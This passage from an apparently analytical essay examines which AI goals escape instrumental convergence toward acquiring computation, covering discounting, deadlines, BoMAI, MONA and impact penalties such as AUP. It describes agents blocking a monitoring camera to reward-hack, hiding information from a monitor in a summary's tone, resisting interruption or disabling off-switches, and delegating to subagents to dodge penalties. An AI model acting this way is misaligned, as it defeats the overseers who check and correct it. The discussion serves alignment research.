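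$$\gamma^{L}\,G>K,\qquad\text{or equivalently}\qquad L<\frac{\ln(G/K)}{\ln(1/\gamma)}$$

An agent with a daily discount factor of 0.9 will wait up to about 22 days for a gain worth ten times what it gives up now, and one with a factor of 0.99 will wait up to about 229 days.

Computers normally return their price a little at a time, so the discount applies both to the wait before the machine starts and to the days over which it works. A machine that returns 5 per cent of its price *K* every day for ever is worth 0.05 × *K* × 1/(1 − γ) on the day it starts. With γ at 0.9, this is half its price, so the agent should refuse the machine even if it can have it today.

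| Daily discount factor | Effective horizon | Longest wait for a single tenfold return | Longest wait for a machine that returns 5% of its price a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 days | about 22 days | Never worth buying |
| 0.99 | 100 days | about 229 days | about 160 days |
| 0.999 | 1,000 days | about 2,301 days | about 3,910 days |

Steep discounting rules out big construction projects first. If a data centre takes two years to build and then pays back all at once, an agent with a daily discount factor of 0.99 needs a gain of more than 1,500 times the cost to justify building it. With a factor of 0.999, slightly more than twice the cost is enough.

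The agent can still gain from quick returns despite the discount, because it can reinvest them. Suppose it rents some servers, earns back twice the rent within a day, and spends everything on more servers. Each round doubles its stake and the discount multiplies the value by 0.9, so each round is worth 1.8 times what it costs. After 30 days the stake has grown about a billionfold, which is still worth 45 million times the original outlay after discounting. The supply of servers would run out well before then, but the discount would not stop the agent, even though the same discount would make it refuse a tenfold return that took a month.

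### Bostrom's argument about discounting

Bostrom considered whether discounting would eventually end an agent's expansion. His agent discounts exponentially, but because nothing travels faster than light, its resources can grow only polynomially (in proportion to some fixed power of the time elapsed). The present value of the resources it will acquire in the far future therefore shrinks towards zero, so one might conclude that after some date further expansion isn't worthwhile.

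Bostrom answered that the present cost of acquiring those resources shrinks too. If the agent launches one more space probe 100 million years from now, the same discount factor reduces both what the probe costs and what it brings in. In the terms used above, a purchase made at time *t* has a present value of

$$\gamma^{t}\left(\gamma^{L}\,G-K\right)$$

The factor outside the brackets is always positive, so it can't turn a good purchase into a bad one. As long as the cost, gain and lag stay the same, an agent that should buy today should also buy in 100 million years.

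That much is right, and it shows that discounting doesn't make an agent lose interest in expansion as time goes on. But the factor γ<sup>L</sup> inside the brackets remains, as Bostrom acknowledged in passing when he wrote that the two discounts match "modulo a constant factor". This factor is close to 1 for a patient agent. If an agent discounts by a factor of 0.9 per day and a probe takes a century to return the resources it used, the factor is about 10<sup>−1671</sup>. The observable universe contains roughly 10<sup>80</sup> atoms, so it is hard to see what the probe could bring back that would make up for such a steep discount. The argument therefore leaves open the possibility that such an agent never starts expanding.

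The lag can also vary. If an agent on its home planet wants computers near other stars to work out answers for it, the answers have to travel back. Suppose the agent multiplies the value of a benefit by 0.99 for each year of delay, builds each probe with resources from its home planet, and expects a tenfold return. It can wait at most about 229 years, so even if its probes travel at nearly the speed of light, it has no reason to send them further than about 115 light years. This limit is less firm if the agent builds later probes out of material that earlier ones have reached, since it would have had to wait for any benefit from that material anyway.

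The cost of a computer and the delay before it yields a return can also fall. An agent with a daily discount factor of 0.9 should refuse a machine that returns ten times its cost after 30 days, because a wait that long requires a return of about 24 times the cost. If the price drops by 60 per cent, the same machine returns 25 times its cost and the agent should buy it. Steep discounting of the future can therefore delay an agent's purchase of computers for years without ruling it out permanently.

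### What an agent can do before a deadline

When a goal has a deadline, the value of a purchase depends on when it is made. Suppose an agent that doesn't discount the future can buy a machine that arrives after two days and then returns 5 per cent of its price each day. The machine needs 20 days to pay for itself, so the agent has to order it at least 22 days before the deadline. After that, the agent should stop buying, and towards the end it may do best to sell its computers while it can still use the money.

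Even with a very short deadline, an agent can have time to acquire more computation if it can rent existing machines within minutes. Suppose an agent has an hour to answer as many questions as it can, and answers one a minute. If it spends the first five minutes renting processors that triple its speed, it answers 165 questions instead of 60. Renting is worthwhile whenever more than seven and a half minutes remain.

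How much an agent can do in an hour also depends on how fast it works. If a person would need ten hours to write a program that spreads a calculation over many rented machines, an agent that works a hundred times faster needs six minutes. Unlike the person, it can recover the investment within the hour. Physical deliveries don't speed up in the same way, so a deadline still rules out new factories long after it stops ruling out software and rented hardware. A designer who relies on a one-hour limit is assuming something about what the agent can do in an hour, and that assumption may become false when the next model comes out.

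An agent may also want resources for protection. In an example from an online forum, a robot has ten minutes to fold laundry, so it has no reason to start a plan that takes a day. But suppose it could make itself safe from interruption in two minutes. This would use a fifth of its working time, and would be worth it if the chance that someone would otherwise switch it off before it had folded anything was above 20 per cent. A much smaller chance would justify the same precaution for an agent that expects thousands of years of reward.

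### The year 2100 clause

In an early online debate about Omohundro's drives, a critic objected that not all utility functions would lead to them. A defender agreed, giving the example of an AI whose utility function makes it turn itself off in the year 2100, so that it doesn't expand indefinitely. The defender thought some other drives were harder to avoid. For instance, it is difficult to write a utility function that allows people to turn an AI off without making the AI want to be off.

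The important word in the reply is "indefinitely". More than seventy years remain until 2100, so an agent with this clause could have almost as much use for a new data centre next year as an agent without it. The clause would begin to affect the agent's purchases only when too little time remained for them to be worth the money.

How the agent behaves at the deadline depends on how the designers write the clause. If they gave zero weight to everything after 2100, the agent would then gain nothing from continuing to run, switching itself off or dismantling its computers. If it was unsure of the date, it would have a reason to keep working, because its clock might be fast and the work might still count. It would lose nothing if the deadline had already passed.

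The goal could also include being switched off. One forum post proposes a penalty for still running at the deadline that is larger than all the reward the agent could earn beforehand. If any policy guarantees shutdown in time, the agent's best policy must guarantee it too. But a commenter pointed out that a real agent might never be sure that it had shut down or that the deadline had passed. This doubt would give it the same kind of reason to act as an agent that keeps checking its paperclips. It might even leave something behind to make sure that it is off. A larger penalty would make it go further, because smaller doubts would be worth removing.

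A deadline for finishing the work also doesn't remove an agent's reasons to protect a lasting result. If the agent has to finish a bridge by 2100 and wants the bridge to stand afterwards, it may still want computers to monitor the bridge or a successor to maintain it.

Trade can also make the distant future matter to an agent with a deadline. The laundry robot does not care about anything after its ten minutes, but someone else may, and could offer to help with the folding now in return for resources later. The robot would then have a reason to build a longer-lived machine to acquire those resources. This is unlikely for laundry, because the partner would have to trust the robot to deliver and the robot would have to build the machine in a few minutes. It is more likely for a capable agent in an economy where contracts about future computing power are normal.

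### Agents that care only about the present step

A fully myopic agent is the extreme case, with γ equal to 0. It chooses each action for its immediate reward and ignores all later rewards. Since 0 raised to any positive power is 0, no computation whose benefit comes in a later step can satisfy the investment condition, however large the gain.

A fully myopic agent can still use computation to search for the best immediate action. If someone handed it a faster processor while it was deliberating, its expected reward could rise. But it has no reason to spend an action on getting the processor, because the benefit would go to later choices, to which it gives no weight. By the definitions used here, extra computation within the current step can be useful to this agent, but computation that it would have to obtain for later steps is useless.

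Whether more computation is useful for such a goal depends on the length of a step. If one action can be a long computer program, that program might rent a thousand servers, run a search on them and return the answer before the step ends.

### A boxed agent whose episode ends when the door opens

The argument that a reward-seeking agent would compete with people for energy concerned an agent with long-term plans. An earlier paper, *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019), describes BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), an agent designed to avoid this. BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and enters rewards between 0 and 1. Their interaction is divided into episodes, and BoMAI chooses its actions to maximise the reward for the current episode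 only.

When the operator presses the button to open the room's only door, the episode ends before the door moves, and any remaining steps receive a reward of 0. The agent can therefore affect the outside world only after its rewards for the episode are fixed. A data centre outside the room would be useless to it, even if it could persuade the operator to go out and build one. The paper presents this as an exception to instrumental convergence, but the exception covers only the outside world. The agent could still benefit from more control over what is in the room, including any spare processors.

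Much of the paper is about closing a gap in this argument. As with the tidy room, the agent's experience fits more than one account of what its reward is. The agent might come to believe that its true reward is whatever the computer's memory eventually contains, and then try to trick the operator into starting some outside process that later alters the memory.

To favour the correct belief, Cohen and colleagues give lower prior probability to models that need more memory to predict what happens during an episode. The prior weight of a model that needs ℓ cells of memory is proportional to β<sup>ℓ</sup>, where β is between 0 and 1. If β is 0.5, a model that needs ten more cells than another starts with about a thousandth of the other's weight. This should favour a model in which the outside world stands still until the door opens, because it should need less memory than one that tracks events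 outside. They prove that as β approaches 0, the probability that the agent eventually settles permanently on harmless models approaches 1.

The proof assumes that any sufficiently accurate but harmful model needs more memory than the true one. The evidence for this is thin and comes from a public leaderboard for reinforcement learning tasks. Among programs that scored above the median, those built for larger environments used more memory. The guarantee also applies only in the long run, and the number of episodes before the agent becomes safe is unknown. Nobody can build the agent as described, because simulating the entire world and a vast number of alternatives would take far more computation than anyone has. The agent itself, however, would have no reason to seek more computation.

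### Short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, describes a method that developers can use in practice, called Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. The method addresses reward hacking, in which a system gets a high reward by doing something its designers would not want. It targets hacks that take several steps, where an early action sets up a later payoff. Buying computers to use later has the same structure.

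In ordinary reinforcement learning, training strengthens an action if it leads to high rewards at any later point in the episode. MONA counts only the reward for the action itself. On its own this would produce a system that can't pursue anything over time, so an overseer adds a second reward for how useful the action seems likely to be in future. In state *s*, the system learns to choose the action *a* that maximises

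$$r^{I}(s,a)+r^{A}(s,a)$$

where *r<sup>I</sup>* is the immediate reward and *r<sup>A</sup>* is the overseer's approval. The foresight comes from the overseer's judgement, so the system learns long plans only where the overseer can see the point of each step.

Farquhar and colleagues state the effect as a theorem about control incentives. An agent has a control incentive over some quantity if it could do better by setting that quantity directly. An ordinary agent has such incentives over every later state and reward in the episode, while a MONA agent has them only over its current state, immediate reward and the approval it gets now. A MONA agent would still gain by making the overseer think well of a bad action, but not by arranging for high rewards later.

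The MONA paper compares ordinary training with MONA in three settings. In the first, a language model wrote test cases for a programming problem, then wrote code that earned reward for passing those tests. With ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that were correct but so simple that poor code would pass them. Its measured reward was high, but its code did badly on separate, better tests. With MONA, the model's measured reward was lower and its code was better.

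In the second setting, a model had to summarise a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then decide from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the right answer every time, while cash flow predicted it only 70 per cent of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The ordinarily trained model learned to hide the nationality in the tone of the summary, describing the same finances more favourably for some nationalities than for others. The MONA model did about as well as possible without knowing the nationality, and changing the nationality on an application did not affect its performance.

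The third setting, Camera Dropbox, is the closest to an investment. An agent on a small grid earns 1 point for pushing a box into a hole and loses 0.01 points with every move. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. The agent can first push a box in front of the camera to block its view, and then score twice. The detour loses a few hundredths of a point now and gains another whole point later, so an agent that looks far enough ahead should take it. Agents with long horizons learned to block the camera, but the MONA agent did not.

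*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports results for a version with neural networks, using data released with the original experiments. Ordinary training led to reward hacking in 91.5 per cent of cases and to the intended behaviour in 7.7 per cent. MONA led to no reward hacking, and to the intended behaviour in 99.9 per cent of cases.

Those results used approval computed from a policy already known to behave well. Heath also tried approval from a simple learned model, which estimated how likely each action was to be part of intended behaviour and how likely it was to be part of a hack. The best run again had no hacking, but the agent behaved as intended only 11.9 per cent of the time. It was trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and Heath notes that an agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to hack.

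None of these agents had a chance to acquire computing power, but the experiments support the general point that training which ignores later payoffs does not teach a system to make sacrifices for them. They don't rule out long-term aims from other sources, and Farquhar and colleagues say that a "character" instilled by developers could still lead a model to pursue reward hacks.

MONA also has drawbacks. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that it could have produced move 37 in the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and Lee Sedol, because expert players at first took the move for a mistake and an overseer would not have approved of it. They do not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, because they thought developers could still detect and correct those systems' reward hacking. It also doesn't prevent hacks that fit into a single step, such as writing code that looks up the expected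 answer to each test. Lengthening the horizon to a fixed number of steps tends to improve performance, but in Camera Dropbox it also made hacking more common.

Approval can reintroduce the long horizon if it depends on later outcomes. When the researchers based approval in the loan setting on the decisions that a frozen copy of the model went on to make, the hidden signals about nationality returned. An overseer who waited for the outcomes and rewarded actions accordingly would recreate ordinary reinforcement learning.

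The same applies to computing power. If the overseer thinks renting more servers is sensible, it will approve of the agent renting them, and the agent will learn to do so even though it gives no weight to what the servers will later produce. Whether such an agent acquires computation therefore depends on how useful its overseer thinks the computation would be.

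## Goals that penalise using resources or changing the world

Designers can also write a penalty for acquiring computation into the goal itself. If every processor an agent uses counts against its final goal, the agent has a reason to economise even when it has plenty of time and computers are free. Some goals mention resources directly. Others penalise changes to the world in general, and it is less obvious whether acquiring a computer counts as a change.

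### A penalty on every unit

Suppose *c* units of computation bring an agent a benefit of 1 − e<sup>−kc</sup>. The benefit rises from 0 towards 1, quickly if *k* is large and slowly if it is small. The goal also subtracts λ for each unit the agent uses:

$$U(c)=1-e^{-kc}-\lambda c$$

When the agent already uses *c* units, a little more computation adds benefit at the rate *k*e<sup>−kc</sup> and penalty at the rate λ. The agent should carry on until the two rates are equal, which happens at

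$$c^{*}=\frac{\ln(k/\lambda)}{k}$$

The benefit grows fastest at the start, at rate *k*. If λ is at least *k*, the penalty for even the smallest amount of computation is at least as large as the benefit, so the best amount is zero.

| Penalty per unit (with *k* = 1) | Best amount of computation | Benefit | Total penalty | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
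| 0.1 | 2.30 | 0.9 | 0.23 | 0.67 |
| 0.01 | 4.61 | 0.99 | 0.05 | 0.94 |
| 0.001 | 6.91 | 0.999 | 0.007 | 0.99 |

So a penalty usually caps an agent's demand for computation, but removes it only if the penalty is steep. Each tenfold cut in the penalty raises the cap by only 2.3 units. Even if the designers are wrong about *k*, the best amount of computation for the agent never exceeds 1/(eλ), or about 37 units when λ is 0.01, because an agent that gets very little from each unit does better to use none.

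This depends on diminishing returns. If an agent with an open-ended goal gets two paperclips from every unit of computation and the penalty per unit, λ, is worth only one, it will want as many units as it can get. A small change in λ can also cause a large change in how much computation an agent wants. If a task takes 100 units and anything less achieves nothing, an agent that values success at 1 will use no computation when λ is above 0.01 and all 100 units when λ is below it.

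### How a penalty differs from a price

The resources needed to acquire computers can restrain an agent in the same way for a while. If each unit takes resources worth 0.1 to the agent, it stops at 2.3 units, just as it would with a penalty of 0.1. But the resources needed per unit can fall. Bostrom notes that once someone can build self-reproducing space probes, one successful launch could eventually bring in much of the observable universe. If additional units took no resources to acquire, an agent without the penalty would take all that were available, while an agent with the penalty would still stop at 2.3.

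The same goes for the earlier agent that keeps checking its 32 paperclips. It stopped after 13 checks only because it lost a small amount with each one. If the goal itself subtracts that amount for each check, the agent stops after 13 however easy checking becomes.

If the goal penalises possession as well as use, an agent can't avoid the penalty by switching off surplus units. With *k* = 1 and λ = 0.1, an agent that had to keep ten units would score slightly below zero, so it would prefer to have none.

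An agent may be able to get more computation out of whatever the penalty counts, though it can't escape the penalty by getting computers cheaply. If the goal penalises energy use and new chips do ten times as many calculations for the same energy, the penalty per calculation falls from 0.1 to 0.01, and the best amount of computation doubles from 2.3 to 4.6. Such an agent would have a reason to design better chips and write better algorithms. Developers who penalise language models for long reasoning during training add a similar term to the training reward, but the model may not end up with a goal that includes it.

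### Baseline, deviation and weight

Designers who want an agent to leave most of the world alone would struggle to list every resource it should not touch. An impact penalty instead penalises the agent according to a general measure of how much it changes the world. The online article *low impact* illustrates the idea with the Sorcerer's Apprentice, whose enchanted broomsticks multiply and keep refilling a cauldron, perhaps to be as certain as possible that it is full. A low-impact agent would fill the cauldron while changing as little else as possible.

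*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) describes how to build such a penalty. Designers first choose a baseline, the state of the world they compare the actual one with. It could be the state in which the agent started, the state the world would now be in if the agent had never acted, or the state that would have followed if the agent had done nothing for just the latest step. The paper calls this last option the stepwise inaction baseline. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that such a baseline is a reference point for measuring change, not a standard of good performance.

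Next, the designers need a measure of deviation, a number for how far the actual state is from the baseline. Finally, they choose a weight, again written λ here, and subtract the weighted deviation from the agent's reward:

$$\text{reward for the task}-\lambda\times\text{deviation from the baseline}$$

The penalty must be weighted so that the agent can still make the changes its task requires. Krakovna and colleagues want an agent that walks around a vase to avoid breaking it, but still breaks eggs when someone asks for an omelette. The penalty should outweigh the few seconds saved by walking through the vase, but not the much larger reward for making the omelette.

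### Low-impact AI

*Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2017) applies the penalty to an agent's whole utility function. The AI maximises *u* − λ*R*, where *u* represents its task and *R* its impact. *u* has an upper bound, because an AI with an unbounded task could always find a gain large enough to justify more impact. An earlier post on the same idea, *The mathematics of reduced impact*, uses an AI that values only the first thousand paperclips. The hope is that it will make some paperclips without converting the universe into "computronium", matter arranged to compute as efficiently as possible.

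The baseline is a world in which nobody succeeds in turning the AI on. To make this a real possibility, Armstrong and Levinstein imagine sending the start signal through an unstable gas that has a tiny chance of blocking it. One of their measures of deviation uses millions or billions of unrelated facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing figures of the Shanghai stock exchange. *R* is the largest difference that turning the AI on makes to the probability of any combination of these facts.

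They note that the AI's own electricity consumption can't be one of the facts, because it would automatically differ between an AI that is on and one that is off. The consumption of the surrounding county could be, if the AI's share is too small to distinguish from normal variation. An AI with this goal could therefore rent a few servers at almost no penalty, but it would incur a large one if it built enough data centres to affect electricity use or share prices. The measure doesn't penalise computation itself, so the AI can keep acquiring it until the difference becomes noticeable.

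This limit has a gap, because a useful AI has to tell people something, and what they do with the information may change the world a great deal. Armstrong and Levinstein therefore consider exempting the content of the AI's message from the penalty. They would compare the actual world with one in which the AI was off and a random process happened to produce the same message. They warn that the message can then be dangerous. If it persuaded its readers to build a data centre, the same message from the random process would have persuaded them too, so the penalty would not count the data centre.

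### Penalising losses or gains in ability

The measure that Krakovna and colleagues propose, relative reachability, is based on what the agent could still bring about. For every possible state of the world, it compares how easily the agent could reach that state from the baseline and from where things actually stand. It then averages the losses and ignores the gains:

$$d=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s\in S}\max\big(R(\text{baseline};s)-R(\text{actual};s),\,0\big)$$

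Here *S* is the set of possible states and *R*(*x*; *s*) is the reachability of *s* from *x*. Breaking a vase makes every state with an intact vase unreachable, so it raises *d*.

Acquiring a computer mostly lets the agent do things it could not do before, and relative reachability does not penalise those gains. It penalises only what the agent uses up or destroys in the process, such as fuel. In the version without discounting, only irreversible changes count, so renting a server that the agent can give back adds no penalty beyond that for the electricity. Relative reachability is therefore a poor candidate for an exception to instrumental convergence. A more recent method, in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025), also counts only negative changes and has the same limitation.

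Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, penalise gains as well. In their method, attainable utility preservation (AUP), the designers supply a set of auxiliary goals. The agent doesn't pursue these goals but keeps track of how well it could achieve them. *Q<sub>i</sub>*(*s*, *a*) is the most it could expect to achieve of auxiliary goal *i* if it took action *a* in state *s* and then devoted itself to that goal. With ∅ for doing nothing, the reward is

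$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a)=R(s,a)-\lambda\,\frac{\sum_i\big|Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,\varnothing)\big|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}$$

Suppose an agent has three auxiliary goals and could achieve 10, 20 and 30 units of them if it did nothing. If renting servers would raise these to 15, 26 and 31, the changes total 12, a fifth of the original 60. Multiplying that fifth by a λ of 0.67 gives a penalty of about 0.13, so the agent should rent the servers only if they add more than that to its reward for the task. If the measure ignored gains, the penalty would be zero.

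Of the three proposals, AUP comes closest to penalising the acquisition of computing power, but its formula can miss such gains. *Q<sub>i</sub>* is the value of the best possible course of action, whether or not the agent can work it out. If the model of the world treats the agent as a perfect planner, a faster processor doesn't change the best course of action, so the penalty is zero. Extra computation counts only if the model includes the agent's limited ability to think, or if the computers are useful for something besides planning. An agent that estimates *Q<sub>i</sub>* from what it expects to achieve would probably register the gain, but the definition doesn't guarantee this.

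Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five small grid worlds. The agent had to avoid pushing a crate irretrievably into a corner, bumping into a person, disabling its own off-switch, putting a vase it had rescued back on a conveyor belt, and blocking a pallet on its way to somebody. The auxiliary goals were 30 randomly generated reward functions unrelated to crates or vases. An ordinary reinforcement learner failed the crate, person and off-switch tests. Relative reachability failed the off-switch and vase tests. AUP passed all five when the agent could plan ahead with an accurate model of its world, and as few as five random auxiliary goals were enough to make the agent cautious.

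None of the five worlds contains a computer to acquire. The nearest equivalent is the off-switch, because an agent that disables it can do far more than one that people have turned off. The agent using AUP, which penalises such gains in ability, left the switch alone, while an agent using a version that penalised only losses disabled it. A penalty meant to keep an agent from acquiring computers would also have to count gains. Krakovna and colleagues point out that penalising gains can also stop an agent from making changes that people want.

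### Choosing the weight

In the AUP experiments, the agent never finished the task when λ was above 1. Reaching the goal earned 1 point but ended the episode, which left the agent unable to pursue any auxiliary goal. That made the scaled penalty equal to λ, so finishing was worth 1 − λ, which is negative when λ is above 1. As in the simple model, a steep enough penalty makes doing nothing the agent's best option.

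Armstrong and Levinstein consider starting with a penalty weight so large that the AI does nothing and gradually lowering it. They don't think this is especially safe, because a million small reductions might make no difference and the next might take the AI straight past useful behaviour to dangerous behaviour. The AI's demand for computation would jump like this if its task took 100 units of computation and any smaller amount were useless. There may also be no weight that works, because people might notice and discuss anything the AI does, and that would itself be a large impact.

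Recent work finds similar trade-offs. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adjust the weight of an AUP-like penalty while a system is running, and prove that above a certain weight the system always takes the baseline action. *RLVP* (2026) reports that when training included a penalty and no reward for the outcome, success at the task fell to zero in every run. A moderate penalty had a smaller effect in *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026), which studied language-model agents that could do each other favours, including some "trap" favours that risked harming an absent team. Penalising such harm cut the rate of harm among the trap favours from 43.9 to 24.1 per cent, but the agents also granted fewer requests, 70.5 per cent instead of 77.5 per cent.

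These results show that penalties can influence trained systems, although the favours did not test whether agents seek computing power. There is still little research on training language-model agents to avoid side effects. According to *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), most work on the question has tested finished systems.

### Computing in order to have less impact

A penalty on impact can give an agent a new use for computers. Suppose an agent knows two ways to do its task, each worth 1 before the penalty. One has an impact of 0.5 and the other has none, but the agent can't tell which is which. If the penalty equals the impact, picking at random gives the agent 0.75 on average. A calculation that identified the method with no impact would raise this to 1. If running the calculation had an impact of 0.1, the agent would still get 0.9, so the calculation would be worthwhile.

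*Low impact* describes the extreme steps an agent might take to reduce its effect on the world. Because the weather is chaotic, almost anything the agent does will eventually alter it, so the agent might build a weather-control system to stop its later actions from having any effect. It might even spread across galaxies to keep everything outside its task as close as possible to how it would have been without the agent. Either plan would require an enormous amount of computation.

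In an online discussion of an early version of Armstrong's proposal, one critic predicted much the same outcome, with the AI using nanotechnology on a massive scale to cancel its own side effects. Another participant replied that the AI can always do nothing. If its task is worth at most 1 and doing nothing has no penalty, it will never choose a plan with an expected penalty above 1. The designers then need only a measure that reliably assigns massive construction projects a penalty above 1.

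This reply is correct if doing nothing incurs no penalty. That is true with the stepwise inaction baseline, because the agent would be comparing inaction with itself. But if the baseline is a world in which nobody turned the AI on, doing nothing may already deviate from it. Someone in the same discussion imagined an AI that receives a yes-or-no question and foresees that the answer will lead to a new energy technology. If refusing to answer would reveal just as much, the AI can't avoid a large impact by staying silent, and it may have a reason to make a great effort to reduce that impact.

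To deal with chaotic effects, Armstrong and Levinstein measure an AI's impact by what the AI can predict. If an AI chooses an undecided voter's breakfast and this happens to swing an election, the choice doesn't count as high impact, because the AI could not have foreseen the result. They note that when an AI is bad at predicting, its actions make less difference to the probabilities it calculates. This measure keeps unpredictable effects on the weather from counting as high impact, but it can also make computation counterproductive, because better predictions can increase the measured impact of the AI's actions.

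Suppose an action is worth 1 and will either raise or lower the chance of a storm by 0.2, and the agent has no idea which. The two possibilities cancel out in its estimate, so the measured impact is zero and the agent gets 1. If it ran a calculation to find out, it would foresee a change of 0.2 either way. With a penalty weight of 10, the penalty would be 2, so the agent would give up the action and get nothing. The calculation therefore has a value of −1, even if it takes no resources. Good's theorem doesn't apply to this agent, because its utility depends on what it can foresee. *Low impact* raises the worry that an agent with such a measure might release poisons as long as it did not know whom they would hurt.

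### Undoing the effects afterwards

Krakovna and colleagues also study agents that cancel their own effects, which they call offsetting. In one of their grid worlds, an agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls and breaks. The vase would have broken if the agent had never acted, so an intact vase is a continuing deviation from the inaction baseline. Under several versions of the penalty, agents took the vase off the belt, collected the reward and then put it back on the belt to break.

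An agent could treat a data centre in the same way, by acquiring the machines, using them for its task, and then dismantling them and putting everything back. It would incur a penalty at every step while it had them, so the baseline would encourage brief use rather than abstention. A measure that counts only effects in the distant future would restrain it even less. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest, among other things, asking how hard it would be to tell, perhaps 50 years later, whether anyone had ever turned the AI on. An agent that used a million processors for a week and cleaned up well might pass that test.

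The stepwise baseline removes the incentive to offset, because it penalises each change once, when the agent makes it. But this also means the agent is penalised only once for acquiring a computer, however long it uses it. In the earlier example, renting servers incurred an AUP penalty of about 0.13. If the servers then added 0.01 to the reward at every step, they would make up for the penalty after 14 steps. AUP would even discourage the agent from giving them back, since losing abilities also counts as a change.

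### Delegating to another system

An agent barred from using much computation can have another system do the computing. If its goal counts only the processors it runs itself, it can pay a cloud service for answers. *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* describes a subtler version of this problem for AUP, using a grid world. A robot earns its reward when any robot reaches a blue button. Its penalty depends on how easily it could reach a red button, which is used as a measure of its power over the world. The parts of a second robot lie nearby.

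With the stepwise baseline, the first robot can assemble the second and program it to do nothing for two turns and whatever it likes after that. This never affects how quickly the first robot could reach the red button, so it incurs no penalty. The first robot then stands still, which never incurs a penalty either. Its penalty would still be zero if the second robot acquired a data centre.

This works only if the first robot gives up control. If it could order the second robot to press the red button, the second robot's power would count as its own. The inaction baseline is somewhat stricter, because it also counts changes that the second robot actually makes to the first robot's prospects. A companion summary, *Subagents and impact measures*, concludes that subagents let an agent gain more power than the penalty is meant to allow, but not lose more. This undermines AUP, which is meant to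 limit power, much more than relative reachability, which is meant to preserve it.

A measure of the whole world, such as Armstrong and Levinstein's, doesn't have this loophole, because it counts the second robot's activities as part of the first one's impact. But it can underestimate impact when one AI would replace another. *Low impact* describes two AIs with the same task, each of which would take over if the other did nothing. If the task called for a data centre, each could build half of it and calculate that its impact was negligible, because the other would have built that half anyway.

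Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, addresses delegation by requiring every system the agent creates to inherit its values. An extended form of AUP is one of five terms in the agent's utility. It ranks below deference to people, keeping the off-switch working and telling the truth, and above the task. The weights are far enough apart that no gain on the task can justify violating a higher term, so the agent could use more computation only if doing so left its auxiliary abilities almost unchanged. Nayebi proves that the probability of a violation stays bounded even if the agent has learned the five terms only approximately. The proof depends on inheritance, but someone could tamper with a descendant's values. Nayebi also proves that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary system will ever misbehave. The inheritance rule also does not obviously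 cover an existing service that the agent pays for answers.

### Using little, and little being used

An agent with the goal "I use little computation" has a reason to delegate, because the goal is agent-relative, meaning that it covers only the agent's own computation. If the agent had only this goal, it would use no computation at all, which is close to a goal of doing nothing. Under the goal "little computation is used anywhere", moving computation to a cloud service wouldn't help, since the service's processors count as much as the agent's own, but the agent would have a reason to interfere with everyone else's computing.

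Suppose other people use a million units of computation. With *c* units of its own, the agent could find and shut down enough machines to reduce their use to 1,000,000 × e<sup>−0.001c</sup>. It wants the total to be as small as possible:

$$\text{total}=c+1{,}000{,}000\,e^{-0.001c}$$

The total is lowest when *c* is about 6,900. Other people then use 1,000 units, so the world uses about 7,900 instead of a million. The agent does far better with 6,900 units than with none, even though each unit it uses counts against its goal. If other people used only 1,000 units to begin with, even the agent's first unit would prevent less than one unit elsewhere, and the agent would want no computation. Whether this goal is an exception to instrumental convergence therefore depends on how much computation everyone else is using.

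Krakovna and colleagues observed such interference in a grid world that represents a sushi restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a customer. Touching the dish doesn't affect how quickly the agent can reach its own goal. When the penalty compared the world with its starting state, agents with the relative reachability or attainable utility measure took the sushi off the belt, because the customer would have changed the world irreversibly by eating it. With either inaction baseline, the agents left the sushi alone, because the customer would have eaten it anyway.

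One compromise is to use an inaction baseline, so that the agent minimises only the computation that happens because of it. This includes the cloud service it hires but not the computation other people would have done anyway. But if the measure compares only the world's total with what it would otherwise have been, the agent can offset its own use by switching off somebody else's machines. It could take over a data centre of 10,000 processors, close another of the same size, and leave the total unchanged. The designers would have to penalise the two changes separately.

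If the agent that wants little computation anywhere shuts down everyone else's computers, its own become the main obstacle to its goal. It then has a reason to dismantle them, unless other people are likely to start computing again, in which case it may keep some running for as long as that threat lasts.

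## Goals about the agent's own inaction, absence or ignorance

Some goals require only that the agent do nothing, be off, or stay ignorant or simple. Whether such a goal is an exception to instrumental convergence depends mostly on its wording, especially on the period it covers. These goals look like the clearest exceptions because they seem to leave the agent nothing to plan.

### Doing nothing

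Suppose an agent's utility is 1 if it takes no action now and 0 if it takes one. It gets the maximum by staying still, and later events can't change that, so extra computation is useless to it in the strict sense. Residual doubt gives it no reason to keep checking, as it did for the 32-paperclip agent, because this agent could not correct a mistake without acting. If the goal counts thinking as an action, running a computation is counterproductive, though having an idle computer still does no harm.

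The answer can change when the goal covers a longer period. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that an engineer will reprogram the agent next week to perform a million actions. The agent regards the reprogrammed machine as itself, and it could prevent the change by taking ten actions today.

| Final goal | Result of doing nothing today | Result of taking the ten actions | Could computation help? |
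|---|---|---|---|
| I take no action now | Certain success | Certain failure | No |
| I never act, from now on | 50% chance of success | Certain failure | No |
| I act as few times as possible | 500,000 actions on average | 10 actions | Yes |
| I am inactive from tomorrow onwards | 50% chance of success | Certain success | Yes, in finding the plan |

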